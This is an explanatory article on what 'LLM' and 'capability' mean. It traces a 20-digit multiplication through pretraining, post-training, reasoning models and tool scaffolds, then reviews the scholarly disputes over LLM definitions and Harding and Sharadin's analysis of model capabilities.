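# What counts as the capability of a language model: base, post-trained and scaffolded systems

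## From trained network to working assistant

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on a very large amount of text to predict how text continues. Developers use these networks to build assistants like ChatGPT and Claude, which answer questions, write code and operate other software. In everyday speech, "LLM" can mean the original network, the same network after further training, or the whole assistant, so a claim that LLMs can or cannot do something may be about any of the three. Developers build an assistant in several steps, some of which change the numbers inside the network while others only add software around it.

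A single request, carried through all the layers, makes them easier to tell apart. Suppose a user asks for the product of two 20-digit numbers:

$$48{,}213{,}907{,}556{,}120{,}938{,}471 \times 73{,}059{,}184{,}226{,}771{,}503{,}962$$

The correct answer is 3,522,468,754,435,170,298,391,848,799,827,534,722,102, which has forty digits. The schoolbook method multiplies every digit of one number by every digit of the other, which makes 400 small products, and adds these up column by column. *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* (2026) breaks written multiplication into such subtasks: multiplying two single digits, working out the carry, and using the carry in the next column. Each subtask is easy, but there are many intermediate results to keep track of, and the layers differ mostly in where those results go.

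### The function and the loop

The network at the centre of an assistant is a mathematical function that takes a list of tokens and returns a probability for every token that could come next. A token is an entry in a fixed vocabulary, usually a fragment of a word. *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (Phuong and Hutter, 2022) gives "cious", "ing" and "pre" as examples and explains that single letters would make the lists very long, while whole words would need a huge vocabulary and leave no way to handle new words. A separate program, the tokenizer, splits the text into tokens and replaces each with its ID number. The network therefore receives a 20-digit number as a list of IDs rather than as a numerical value. Those IDs may stand for single digits or for groups of two or three, depending on the tokenizer.

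In Phuong and Hutter's notation the function is

$$\hat{P}_\theta(x[t+1] \mid x[1:t]),$$

the estimated probability of token number $t+1$ given the first $t$ tokens. The symbol $\theta$ stands for the weights, the numbers that training sets. The architecture, nowadays almost always a design called the transformer, lays down which arithmetic operations happen in which order, and the weights are the numbers that go into those operations. Architecture and weights together determine the output for any input. With a vocabulary of only three tokens, in an example from Williamson (2026), in *AI and humanity's long conversation*, the output might be (0.01, 0.1, 0.89). Williamson also points out that "neural network" is ambiguous even among specialists, who use it both for the whole family of functions that an architecture allows and for one member of the family with its weights filled in. Llama 3.1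 8B, a model that anyone can download, is one such member.

*Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (Shanahan, 2024) describes the function as completely passive until someone embeds it in a larger system. The smallest such system is a sampling loop, a few lines of code that pass the tokens so far to the function, pick one token from the resulting distribution, append it to the list, and repeat until they pick a special end token or the text reaches a length limit.

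Most loops have a setting called the temperature, $\tau$, that controls how they pick the next token. The loop raises each probability to the power $1/\tau$ and rescales the results so that they sum to one. At $\tau = 1$ it samples with exactly the probabilities that the function returned. Near $\tau = 0$ it almost always takes the most likely token, and at very high values every token becomes about equally likely. Two people can therefore run the same weights on the same multiplication and get different digits.

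Two features of the loop matter for long arithmetic. Each call to the function passes through the same fixed number of layers, which limits how much calculation can go into any one token. The model also normally writes digits from left to right. The answer begins with 3522, but the schoolbook method produces those digits last, after all the carries from the right.

### Pretraining

The weights start out as random numbers, and the output is then close to a uniform distribution over the vocabulary. Pretraining gives them useful values. Developers cut a large collection of text into chunks, run the network on each chunk, and check how much probability it gave to each token that actually came next. The measure is the loss,

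$$\text{loss}(\theta) = -\sum_t \log \hat{P}_\theta(x[t+1] \mid x[1:t]).$$

A token given probability 1 adds nothing to the sum, while one given a tiny probability adds a lot. The training program then uses calculus to find the direction to change every weight so that the loss falls, and takes a small step that way: $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla \text{loss}(\theta)$, where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Williamson reproduces samples from a small transformer during its training on Shakespeare. Prompted with "to be or not", it produces noise after 200 steps, English words and a speaker's name after 1,000, and something that passes for Shakespeare at a glance after 2,400. For a leading model, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the same procedure runs for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

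The result is a base model, a network trained only to predict the next token. Williamson compares it to a slightly lossy compression of the internet, in which insults, lies and gibberish turn up about as often as in the training text.

A base model given a multiplication problem continues the text. If the input is the two numbers with a multiplication sign between them and an equals sign at the end, a string of digits is a likely continuation. If the input is the question in words, the continuation might instead be a second question, as on an exercise sheet, or a forum reply recommending a calculator.

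Engineers can steer how a model continues text without any training, by changing the input and leaving the weights as they are. *Talking About Large Language Models* (Shanahan, 2022) describes a hidden prefix that announces a conversation between a human and a knowledgeable AI agent, gives two sample questions with their answers, and ends with the user's real question and the agent's name. The most likely continuation is an answer. If the samples also spell out their intermediate steps, a technique called chain-of-thought prompting, the continuation is likely to include such steps too.

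### Post-training

Post-training is all the training after pretraining that changes the weights. Leading companies mostly keep their recipes private, so *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) is a convenient guide. The team started from the Llama 3.1 base models, applied three kinds of training in sequence, and published the weights after each. Anyone can therefore download four versions of the 8-billion-parameter network that have the same architecture but different weights.

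Supervised fine-tuning comes first in their recipe. The training data consist of prompts paired with good completions, and the procedure is still next-token prediction, now on text in which a question reliably precedes an answer. The result is a simple chat model. Given the multiplication, it will typically answer at once, with a short sentence and a number of about forty digits. The reply contains no partial products, so any that the network uses must exist inside the function calls. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (Bai, Pres and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a small network that handles its intermediate steps internally, and finds that it uses attention, the transformer's mechanism for drawing on earlier positions in the text, to store the products of pairs of digits and retrieve them later.

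The next stage is preference training, in which people, or other models standing in for them, compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a second network to predict these judgments, then trains the chat model to write answers that the second network scores highly. Lambert and colleagues instead used direct preference optimization, which trains the chat model on the pairs themselves. Some of their pairs compared the fine-tuned model's answers with those of other models. On the multiplication, preference training probably affects the style of the reply more than the digits, because a rater without a calculator cannot tell which of two 40-digit numbers is right. The model may learn to put commas between the thousands, offer to show the working, or perhaps warn that such a long product is worth checking.

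A program can, and that is the idea behind reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a name that Lambert and colleagues introduced. Here the training tasks have answers that software can check automatically. *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) writes the reward for a response $y$ to a prompt $p$ as

$$r(p,y) = v(p,y) \in \{0,1\},$$

where $v$ is the checking program. It can be very short. An example in *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) extracts the final number from the response, compares it with the known answer, and returns 1 or 0. Multiplication suits the method well, since a computer can make up any number of problems and solve them exactly.

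The most common algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares several responses to the same problem. If the sampling loop produces eight responses and two end in the right number, the average reward is 0.25, so the two correct responses lie 0.75 above the average and the other six lie 0.25 below it. After some rescaling, the algorithm adjusts the weights so that the tokens of the correct responses become more likely and those of the wrong ones less likely. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average and the responses produce no change in the weights, a problem that *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) aims to solve. Training on 20-digit products therefore needs at least an occasional success, and developers may have to begin with shorter numbers. Some researchers also skip supervised fine-tuning and apply RLVR directly to a base model.

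Because the checker tests only the final number, the text before it can take any form that helps. Developers usually produce reasoning models this way. A reasoning model is post-trained to write a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) gives a very small-scale example of such steps. For 983 × 43, the output splits the numbers into (900 + 80 + 3) and (40 + 3) and lists the partial products, between tags that separate the working from the answer. For the 20-digit request, a reasoning model might write that the first number times 2 is 96,427,815,112,241,876,942, that the first number times 6 is 289,283,445,336,725,630,826, shifted one place to the left, and so on for each digit of the second number, before it adds up the rows.

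All of this text goes back into the network as input. Every later call can use a partial product that has already been written, so the network no longer has to fit the whole calculation into the tokens of the answer. Post-training changed the weights to make this kind of text likely, but while the model works on the user's numbers, the weights stay fixed and only the text grows.

### More computation with the same weights

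Test-time compute is the computation a model uses while answering, with its weights fixed. A developer can increase it by letting the chain of steps run longer. The same reasoning model might stop after a single pass through the rows or continue and redo the sum another way.

The other option is to make more attempts. At a temperature above zero, the loop can produce, say, sixteen separate answers to the multiplication, and something then has to choose among them. A program that counts is enough for a majority vote. A more selective program could check the answers by casting out nines. The digit sums of the two factors are 85 and 87, which leave remainders of 4 and 6 when divided by nine. Since 4 × 6 = 24, which leaves a remainder of 6, the digit sum of the correct product must also leave 6, and it does, at 186. This filter would reject about eight out of nine random wrong answers without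 multiplying two long numbers. Researchers can also compare the attempts with the known answer and count a success if any of them matches, as in pass@k, but a user who needs the product does not have that answer.

### The scaffold

Such programs around a model form its scaffold, the software that chooses the model's input, runs its tool calls, keeps state and determines when to stop. Many papers call it a "harness" instead. Even a plain chatbot has a simple scaffold, which Shanahan describes as two loops: an inner one that samples the tokens of a reply and an outer one that alternates between the user's messages and the replies. Bengio and colleagues define scaffolding as additional software built to help a model with certain tasks, for example by giving it access to a calculator. They also distinguish a model such as GPT-5 from a system such as ChatGPT, which combines several models with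 a chat interface, web access and other components.

With a Python tool, Python does the multiplication instead of the network. The scaffold adds to the input a description of the tool and the format for calling it. The model then generates a line of code in that format, `print(48213907556120938471 * 73059184226771503962)`. The scaffold detects the format, pauses the sampling loop and passes the line to a Python interpreter, an ordinary program that handles whole numbers of any length exactly. It adds the interpreter's output to the list of tokens and restarts the loop, and the model generates a sentence containing the forty-digit product. The weights do not change during this exchange, although they may have changed beforehand, because developers often include tool calls in post-training. The network now has to select Python, copy the two twenty-digit factors correctly into the code, and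 copy the product correctly into its answer.

The scaffold can also provide memory by saving a result to a file and adding it to the input of a later conversation. If the user asks for the same product the next day, the system can return the stored digits without multiplying again. If the line of code contains a typing error, the scaffold can send the error message back to the model and let it try again.

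Training can improve a system by changing only its scaffold. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) presents a method that keeps the base model's weights fixed and learns an explicit program, along with the weights of the small components that the program calls.

In 2022 Phuong and Hutter complained that papers on neural networks often leave out the wrapper algorithms that call the network, although "sometimes the magic happens there". In the system with the Python tool, the trained network wrote the line of code with every digit in its place, and the scaffold passed it to the interpreter and returned the result. The interpreter did the arithmetic, as it would have for any other program that called it. When this system answers correctly, it is therefore unclear whether the ability to multiply belongs to the network, the interpreter or the whole system.

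## What people mean by "LLM" when they say what LLMs can do

Someone who sees the system with the Python tool return the forty-digit product may report that LLMs can multiply 20-digit numbers. Someone else may object that Python did the multiplying. They can agree on everything the system did and still disagree about the report, because they use "LLM" for different things. Researchers have proposed several definitions, and whether most systems in everyday use count as LLMs depends on which definition is used.

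### Five uses of the word

Shanahan uses "LLM" only for what he calls the "bare-bones" model, meaning the architecture with its trained weights, so ChatGPT is an application built around an LLM. Both a base model and the same network after post-training count as LLMs in this sense. In 2022, Shanahan concluded that preference training complicates his account only slightly, since the tuned network still models the distribution of human text, slightly skewed towards what raters like. In a thought experiment, he supposed that developers with an astronomical number of raters and an immense amount of time could train a network from random weights on human approval alone, and that it would end up with abilities comparable to those of a network trained on text. He inferred that the finished function matters more than the process that made it. His argument predates reasoning models and applies to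 them only in part. RLVR still produces a function of the required kind, but a network that writes pages of working because a checker rewarded its final answers is less clearly a model of how people write.

Shanahan places increasingly capable systems above the bare-bones model: a chat agent, then systems that take images as well as text, then ones that can fetch web pages or run Python, and finally robots and avatars. He built this hierarchy to ask when the word "belief" is appropriate. A person who wonders whether a pot is full of water can walk over and look, which a plain chat agent cannot do, and Shanahan thinks that talk of belief needs fewer caveats as systems come closer to doing this. Some readers took the 2022 paper to mean that chatbots are *just* next-token predictors and therefore cannot have beliefs. In a 2024 clarification, Shanahan rejected that reductionist reading, regretted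 some of his wording, and explained that he was asking how people should use certain words. He also denied intending to support deflationary views of what LLMs can do, so his strict definition is not an argument that ChatGPT lacks some ability.

Trott's *Language models vs. "LLM-equipped software tools"* quotes a post in which the computational linguist Tal Linzen recommends that scientists work with a clear definition of an LLM, for example a model trained only with self-supervision. In self-supervised training, the right answers come from the text itself, such as the next token of a document, rather than from human labels or rewards. Linzen also wrote that a system combining an LLM with, say, a Python interpreter is "no longer an LLM", even if it looks like one to a programmer who calls it through OpenAI's interface. Taken literally, his definition excludes almost every model that the public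 has used, because companies post-train their assistants. But Linzen offered it only as an example and may not have wanted that consequence.

Trott explains why a scientist might want such a narrow term. Researchers disagree about whether exposure to language is enough to develop theory of mind, the ability to represent what other people believe and want. If a network trained only to predict text behaves as if it had theory of mind, that supports the view that language is enough. Behaviour that appears only after engineers add a symbolic memory doesn't support that view. A chat model is also awkward to use as evidence, because raters' judgments, and not only text, have shaped it.

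Trott proposes calling a model together with its surrounding software an "LLM-equipped software tool". His reason is that somebody who wants to build a maths tutor, and reads that LLMs are good at arithmetic, needs to know whether the result came from a model with a calculator. He uses "vanilla" LLM to mean the tokenizer, the weights and the resulting next-token predictions. A chat model without tools falls between the two terms, because fine-tuning has made it less than vanilla but it has no other software to use. He admits that it is hard to decide what counts as part of a tool-using system (for example, whether it includes every page that a search engine indexes), and he links this problem to the philosophical debate over whether a notebook can be part of someone's mind.

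Researchers, journalists and legislators all use "LLM" without an agreed meaning, as Rogers and Luccioni (2024), in *Position*, observe. They offer three criteria of their own:

- An LLM models text and can generate it from context.
- It has had large-scale pretraining, with an admittedly arbitrary threshold of one billion tokens for English.
- People use it for transfer learning, which means that they apply what it picked up from the text to other tasks, by fine-tuning or prompting.

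"Large" refers here to the training data rather than the network, so BERT, an older model that fills in masked words, counts as an LLM. So does tinyBERT, a compressed version with only 4.4 million parameters. An n-gram model, which is essentially a table of how often short word sequences occur, also counts if its corpus is large enough. The earlier system word2vec does not, although it was trained on over 100 billion tokens, because it produces numerical representations of words rather than text. People who say that LLMs can write software don't mean n-gram models, so their claim can apply to only some of the LLMs under this definition.

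People ordinarily use "LLM" to mean whatever system answers the question. In *Happy, those able to know the causes of things* (2026), the mathematician Nestor Guillen writes that OpenAI obtained a result on the Navier–Stokes equations from its "internal LLM", but does not describe what else the system contained. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities* lists tendencies that xAI's Grok 4 shares with "all LLMs".

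The table applies these uses to five cases. Some entries extend a definition to a case that its author did not discuss.

| | Shanahan | Linzen | Trott | Rogers and Luccioni | Ordinary usage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | LLM | LLM | Vanilla LLM | LLM | LLM |
| Chat model | LLM, slightly skewed | Not an LLM, taken literally | LLM, but not vanilla | LLM | LLM |
| Reasoning model | LLM, if any function from tokens to probabilities will do | Not an LLM, taken literally | LLM, but not vanilla | LLM | LLM |
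| Model with a Python tool | System containing an LLM | Not an LLM | LLM-equipped software tool | Only the network inside clearly qualifies | LLM |
| Product that runs many attempts in parallel | System containing an LLM | Probably not an LLM | LLM-equipped software tool | Only the network inside clearly qualifies | LLM |

Only the base model counts as an LLM in every column, and few people outside research use one. Even the strict definitions have to include some software, since anyone who says that a base model wrote a sonnet is already counting the sampling loop. Running that loop sixteen times and taking a vote adds only more calls to the same model and a program that counts the votes, so it is not obvious why the result of one run should be the LLM's own work and the result of sixteen should not.

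The scores can differ a lot between rows. According to Scientific American, xAI reported at the launch of Grok 4 that the model on its own scored 25.4 percent on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 expert-written questions. With tools such as code execution and web search it scored 38.6 percent, and Grok 4 Heavy, a version that uses multiple AI agents, scored 44.4 percent. In ordinary usage, all three are LLM scores. Under Shanahan's definition, only the 25.4 percent is the LLM's own score, and under Linzen's criterion none of the three systems is an LLM.

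### A separate name for reasoning models

Before reasoning models appeared, Subbarao Kambhampati, who studies automated planning at Arizona State University, argued that LLMs cannot plan. In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024), he called them "n-gram models on steroids" that reconstruct likely completions, a process he named approximate retrieval. To check this, he suggested disguising the names of the actions and objects in a planning problem, which removes the familiar words that could guide retrieval without changing the problem's logic.

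OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. About a week later, *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) reported results on 600 problems about restacking three to five blocks. The best earlier model, Llama 3.1 405B, had solved 62.6 percent of them, and no earlier model had reached 5 percent on the disguised versions. o1-preview, an early version of o1, solved 97.8 percent of the plain problems and 52.8 percent of the disguised ones. When the researchers replaced the disguise with random strings, in case the old one was in o1's training data, it solved 37.3 percent. On a set of longer problems that needed plans of at least 20 steps, it solved only 23.6 percent.

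In the paper's title, Valmeekam and colleagues still denied that LLMs can plan, but left open whether "LRMs", large reasoning models, can. They used the new label partly because OpenAI had presented o1 as a new series and restarted its numbering, and partly because o1 varies its computation with the problem, whereas the time an earlier model takes depends only on the length of its output. They guessed that OpenAI had combined an LLM with a system, trained by reinforcement learning, that steers and selects private chains of thought. Although they admitted they were speculating about the mechanism, they called o1 fundamentally different in nature from previous LLMs. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) made the same distinction a month later.

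Other writers count large reasoning models (LRMs) as LLMs. Marcus, in *When billion-dollar AIs break down over puzzles a child can do*, calls LRMs the "newest variant" of LLMs, and the programmer Simon Willison writes of "reasoning" LLMs. Published training recipes support this grouping, at least for the models they describe, because reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) changes a model's weights but not its architecture.

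The Arizona group probably did not change what it counted as an LLM to save its thesis. It classed the smaller o1-mini as an LRM even though the model solved 56.6 percent of the plain problems, fewer than Llama, so it was not assigning the label by score. The group had also never denied that a system containing an LLM could plan. Earlier work had reached 82 percent on a subset of the same problems by running an LLM in a loop with a program that checks each plan.

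But their distinction is hard to defend on another point. By "vanilla LLMs" they mean large transformers fine-tuned with reinforcement learning from human feedback, so unlike Trott, they already count post-trained models as LLMs. If a network is still an LLM after reinforcement learning on human judgments, it is unclear why reinforcement learning on chains of thought should make it something else. The label makes more sense if o1 did more than generate text, for instance by comparing several chains before it answered, but they had to guess whether it did.

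### Whether tool use makes a system neurosymbolic

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of deep learning, advocates neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with programs that work on explicit symbols and rules. In *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus (2025) calls GPT-2 "a pure LLM", doubts that GPT-4 was one, and is certain that OpenAI's o3 is not one when it runs Python. He quotes the AI researcher François Chollet, who finds it obvious that an LLM with a code interpreter is neurosymbolic. Marcus sees Grok 4's higher exam scores with tools as vindication of neurosymbolic AI.

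In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, Marcus later extended the argument to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, whose source code had leaked. He pointed to a central file of 3,167 lines with 486 branch points, and concluded that Claude Code is better because it is neurosymbolic, not because of scaling.

One reply is that Marcus has weakened his position. An anonymous commenter in a discussion titled *o3 and Grok 4 accidentally vindicate neurosymbolic AI* called the essay a surrender and said that, if Python counts, the major companies have been "winning" since 2022. The record mostly supports Marcus. He wrote in a 2018 paper, which the essay quotes, that the field should keep deep learning as one tool among many and integrate it with symbolic systems. He also says, in a post that the aggregator traeai copied, that he does not consider the laboratories' use of harnesses a failure.

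Richard Sutton disagrees with the recommendation. His "bitter lesson" is that methods that exploit more computation eventually outperform methods built on human knowledge of the problem. He told *Nature* (also carried in *Scientific American*) that adding a symbolic, more manually crafted element is "probably a mistake". Marc Brooker (2025) argues on his blog that tools need not conflict with this lesson, because an agent that writes and runs code has a powerful means of discovery without anyone having to encode how people think. Much depends on who decides when to use the tool. Marcus writes that OpenAI built the capacity in rather than letting the network learn it, but often engineers supply the interpreter and post-training teaches the network when to call it.

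Marcus's category is also too broad unless he limits which symbolic code counts. A tokenizer and a sampling loop are ordinary symbolic programs, and he notes that all the world's software relies on symbol manipulation. If any symbolic code around a network were enough, GPT-2 would be neurosymbolic, because it uses both programs to generate text. He could require that the code carry out part of the task. The Python interpreter in the multiplication example would meet that condition, but the sampling loop would not.

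The leak doesn't provide enough evidence for his explanation of Claude Code's success. The source code shows what the scaffold contains but not how much it contributes to that success. Measuring that would require running the same model with and without the scaffold, and running a weaker model inside it.

### LeCun on the path to human-level intelligence

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who left Meta in 2025 to found a company, said repeatedly in 2026 that LLMs will not lead to human-level intelligence, including to an audience in Paris in September (Alliancy, *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine*, 2026). The News International's *Yann LeCun's 'world model' AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence* quotes him as granting that they are becoming really good at generating code. His alternative is a world model, a system that learns how its surroundings behave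 and predicts the results of an action.

In his February speech in India, as reported in Hindustan Times' *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence*, he said that training only on text cannot produce human-level intelligence and that LLMs cannot predict the consequences of actions. He also said that current systems built on LLMs lack intuitive understanding of the physical world, persistent memory and the ability to plan. The first claim is about training data, the second about a kind of network, and the third about existing products, and somebody could accept any one of them and reject the others.

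The denial about text comes with a calculation, which IT Home's *Training AI on Text Alone Can Never Reach Human-Level Intelligence* (2026) reports in more detail. A large model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens at about three bytes each, and LeCun rounds the total to 100 terabytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, with roughly two megabytes a second passing along the optic nerve, and

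$$16{,}000 \times 3{,}600 \text{ s} \times 2 \text{ MB/s} \approx 115 \text{ TB}.$$

So the child has received about as many bytes as the model. Equal totals cannot explain a difference in ability, so the argument has to rest on what vision contains that text leaves out. LeCun thinks text captures only a narrow, abstract part of what people know, but the byte count does not support this, because successive moments of vision are largely repetitive. People blind from birth also reach human intelligence without visual input, although they have touch, hearing and movement. Even a sound argument about text would not apply to the many current models that also train on images, which Rogers and Luccioni still count as LLMs as long as they output text.

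LeCun's denial about actions is broader. He holds that agentic systems must be able to predict the consequences of their actions and that LLMs cannot do this. Claude Code edits files, runs programs and reacts to the results, so he must either mean something more demanding by "agentic" or be thinking of physical action. Physical action seems likely, since his usual evidence is that no robot can do what a cat can.

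LeCun gave similar evidence in November, after an Anthropic mathematician announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made in collaboration with Claude and Musk declared that superintelligence had arrived. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) reports LeCun's reply that there is still no fully autonomous driving, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in 20 hours of practice. Users objected that the 17-year-old had already had 17 years of training, and that self-driving cars with better-than-human skills already carry paying customers. If LeCun is right about cars and robots, his examples count against Musk's claim of general superintelligence. They are much weaker evidence about LLMs, since today's robots could be failing because of their sensors, their training data or how engineers have used a language model, if they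 have used one at all.

### Three claims behind "LLMs cannot"

A sentence of the form "LLMs cannot do X" can deny X of base models, of any network of this kind after any training, or of any system that contains such a network. Write $M_\theta$ for the network with weights $\theta$, $\theta_0$ for the weights after pretraining alone, and $S[M_\theta]$ for the system that results from putting the network into a scaffold $S$. The three denials are then

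$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{base model:} \quad & \neg X(M_{\theta_0}) \\
\text{any training:} \quad & \neg X(M_\theta) \text{ for every } \theta \text{ that training can reach} \\
\text{any system:} \quad & \neg X(S[M_\theta]) \text{ for every such } \theta \text{ and every } S
\end{aligned}
$$

If no system containing the network can do X, then no trained network can do X alone, because a network with a plain sampling loop is already a minimal system. If no trained network can do X, the base model can't either. Claims that a model can do X carry over in the opposite direction, from the base model to trained networks to systems. If a base model multiplies correctly, then some trained network and some system can multiply. But if a system with Python multiplies correctly, we still don't know whether any network could have done it alone.

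To support the claim that base models can't do a task, researchers need to test base models on it, with enough attempts and with prompts that a correct answer would naturally continue. A chat model's failure is poor evidence for this claim, because post-training may have suppressed an ability the base model has.

It is harder to establish that no training would enable an LLM to do a task. Failures of current models can't establish this, because a model trained differently might succeed. The claim needs a general argument about the architecture or about what training can find. One possible starting point is the fixed number of layers per token, but this mainly limits answers that the network gives without writing out intermediate steps.

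For many tasks, the claim that no system containing an LLM can do them is plainly false. Valmeekam and colleagues ran Fast Downward, a conventional planning program, on their 600 block problems, and it solved them all in about a quarter of a second each on average. They also note that LLMs are good at translating problems between formats. A system in which an LLM translates the problem and Fast Downward solves it can therefore plan, but we learn little about LLMs from this. The claim is interesting only if no available program already does the task, or if the speaker limits what else the system may contain.

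### Changing the referent after a result

Suppose a sceptic says LLMs cannot multiply 20-digit numbers. When a system with a Python tool returns the right product, the sceptic replies that it is not really an LLM. An enthusiast cites the same result to claim that LLMs can multiply. When a customer runs the bare weights and gets wrong digits, the enthusiast replies that nobody uses LLMs like that. The sceptic has narrowed "LLM" to exclude the tool, while the enthusiast has widened it to include the tool. Both replies may be reasonable as descriptions of the system, but if people can choose between these meanings after seeing each result, no result can prove their claim wrong.

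LLM enthusiasts can also choose whether to cite benchmark scores for a model alone or with tools. In its review of Grok 4, Epoch AI objects that xAI's release charts included scores with a Python tool for two mathematics competitions that contestants are meant to take by hand. Such a score may be accurate for the system with Python, but a reader who compares it with human results, or with the score of a model that had no tools, will draw the wrong conclusion.

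Narrowing a term can be honest, because new kinds of system sometimes need new names. A fair test is whether the speaker applies the narrower meaning to failures as well as successes. Marcus does this in part. He counts reasoning models' failures on the Tower of Hanoi puzzle without code against LLMs, and their successes with code in favour of hybrids, which is consistent if running code is what makes a system a hybrid. But his 2025 essay also describes reasoning models as using search and repeated attempts, techniques taken from symbolic AI. By that standard the models that failed were already partly symbolic, so their failures count against hybrids too. In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI* he contrasts spending another trillion dollars on LLMs with spending it on hybrids, although by his own account the leading companies are already building hybrids.

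An enthusiast who credits LLMs with everything that systems built on them achieve must also count those systems' failures as failures of LLMs, including those caused by a bad search result or a faulty tool.

Both sides could avoid much of this argument by agreeing before the test which weights they mean, which tools and how many attempts they allow, and whether the claim covers future training. Before o1 came out, for example, a sceptic might have predicted that no transformer pretrained on text, after any further training, would solve half of the disguised block problems in a single attempt without tools. o1-preview's score of 52.8 percent would have refuted that prediction, unless OpenAI's hidden procedure chose among several chains of thought. People would still have argued, but about how o1 produces its answers, which is a factual question that OpenAI's engineers could settle.

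## What it is for a model to have a capability

People who agree on the weights, the tools and the number of attempts can still disagree about whether a system can multiply if it gets 90 of 100 products right with one prompt and none with another. Philosophers have argued for more than a century about what "can" means for people, and Harding and Sharadin applied that debate to language models in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024). They argue that, roughly, a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) adopts this as its definition. Each part of the definition needs explaining, starting with what the model is.

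### The model and its background conditions

Harding and Sharadin identify an LLM with its core function. This is roughly Shanahan's bare-bones model, except that the function returns raw scores for the next token, which a later step turns into probabilities. They treat everything around the function as a background condition of the test: the tokenizer, the temperature, the prompt, a company's hidden instructions, its content filters and any program that runs the model's code. They argue that researchers vary these things and still talk about the same model. Some have even raised a model's score on a set of abstract puzzles by replacing its tokenizer. Harding and Sharadin admit that the boundary is largely conventional but defend it as useful for evaluation.

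A capability claim also needs a set of questions and a rule for what counts as success. For adding two-digit numbers, a question is a pair such as (23, 34) and success is the output 57. A prompting strategy turns the pair into a text input, such as "What is 23 + 34?". A benchmark fixes one such set of questions and one scoring rule. Harding and Sharadin argue that benchmarks can't define capabilities, because most capabilities have no benchmark and some, such as making new scientific discoveries, may never have a good one.

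Some philosophers would object to attributing abilities to a mathematical function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010), which John Maier and Sophie Kikkert revised in 2025, reserves the word for powers that relate an agent to an action, so a glass can be fragile but has no abilities. Harding and Sharadin, who don't claim that models are agents, point out that people also describe instruments as able to do things, for instance when they hope that a detector at the Large Hadron Collider will be able to detect the Higgs boson.

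### Reliable success under some conditions

Harding and Sharadin think that most machine-learning researchers implicitly rely on what they call the orthodox analysis:

$$M \text{ can } \varphi \iff \text{there are background conditions } B \text{ under which } M \text{ reliably succeeds at } \varphi.$$

The word "reliably" excludes success by luck. To show why it is needed, Harding and Sharadin imagine a model called UNIFORM, which ignores its input and picks each token uniformly at random from its vocabulary. UNIFORM could produce any answer that a real LLM produces. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, it would answer "What is 23 + 34?" with the single token 57 and then the end token about once in ten billion tries, but nobody would conclude that it can add. The philosopher Anthony Kenny made a similar point with a hopeless darts player who hits the bullseye once in a lifetime. Harding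 and Sharadin set no threshold for reliability because it depends on the capability, and for hate speech even one success may be a concern.

The orthodox analysis requires success under *some* conditions because a capable model can fail under others. Harding and Sharadin's example is Kevin, who can tell Ming vases from forgeries. He makes mistakes when he is distracted or the light is poor, but he still has the ability. Cognitive scientists call this stable ability competence and distinguish it from performance, which varies. An LLM's performance similarly varies with the prompt and the sampling method.

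Li, Yuan and Xu (2026), in *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement*, describe a Baidu model whose score on BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, fell by almost half, to 25.14, after further pretraining. The model often gave the correct answer and then kept writing, because the training program had left the end-of-text token out of the loss. When the team restored the token and trained again, the score reached 66.44, higher than before the extra training. Under the orthodox analysis, the faulty model probably already had much of this ability, since a sampling loop that stopped after the first answer would have been a suitable background condition. Li and colleagues define a capability as a stable pattern of behaviour over groups of similar questions, where similarity depends partly on the required form of the answer. This lets them separate failures of format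 from failures of reasoning.

### Right answers by coincidence

For Harding and Sharadin, reliable success is still not enough for a model to have a capability, because the model can get the right answers by doing something other than the task. Kevin might have memorised the labels of all the test vases. Or he might be sorting the vases by condition, if the forgeries happen to be the damaged ones.

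A user might tell a chat model to output 57 whatever the question, and then ask for 23 + 34. In a second version, the user instead tells the model to answer with a random number between 50 and 60, and it happens to pick 57. Both answers are correct, but neither is evidence that the model can add.

By themselves, these examples don't refute the orthodox analysis. Only 38 of the 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers add up to 57, so a model given the first instruction would nearly always be wrong and would fail the reliability requirement. But a small change makes the example a real counterexample. Harding and Sharadin allow a prompting strategy to be any function from questions to inputs, so the strategy could work out the sum itself and tell the model to output that number. Any model that can copy a number would then be right every time, so the orthodox analysis implies that it can add.

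They also cite two cases from actual research. The older model BERT scored well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another, largely by using crude rules such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. Its performance dropped on examples that researchers wrote to make these rules fail. Other researchers tested GPT-4's causal reasoning on a dataset of causes and effects and found that it had memorised most of the dataset.

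### What it means for a model to try

Harding and Sharadin's remedy is to ignore outputs that come from the model doing something else. They replace the orthodox analysis with a conditional one:

$$M \text{ can } \varphi \iff \text{under some } B, \text{ reliably across questions: if } M \text{ tries to } \varphi, \text{ then } M \text{ succeeds}.$$

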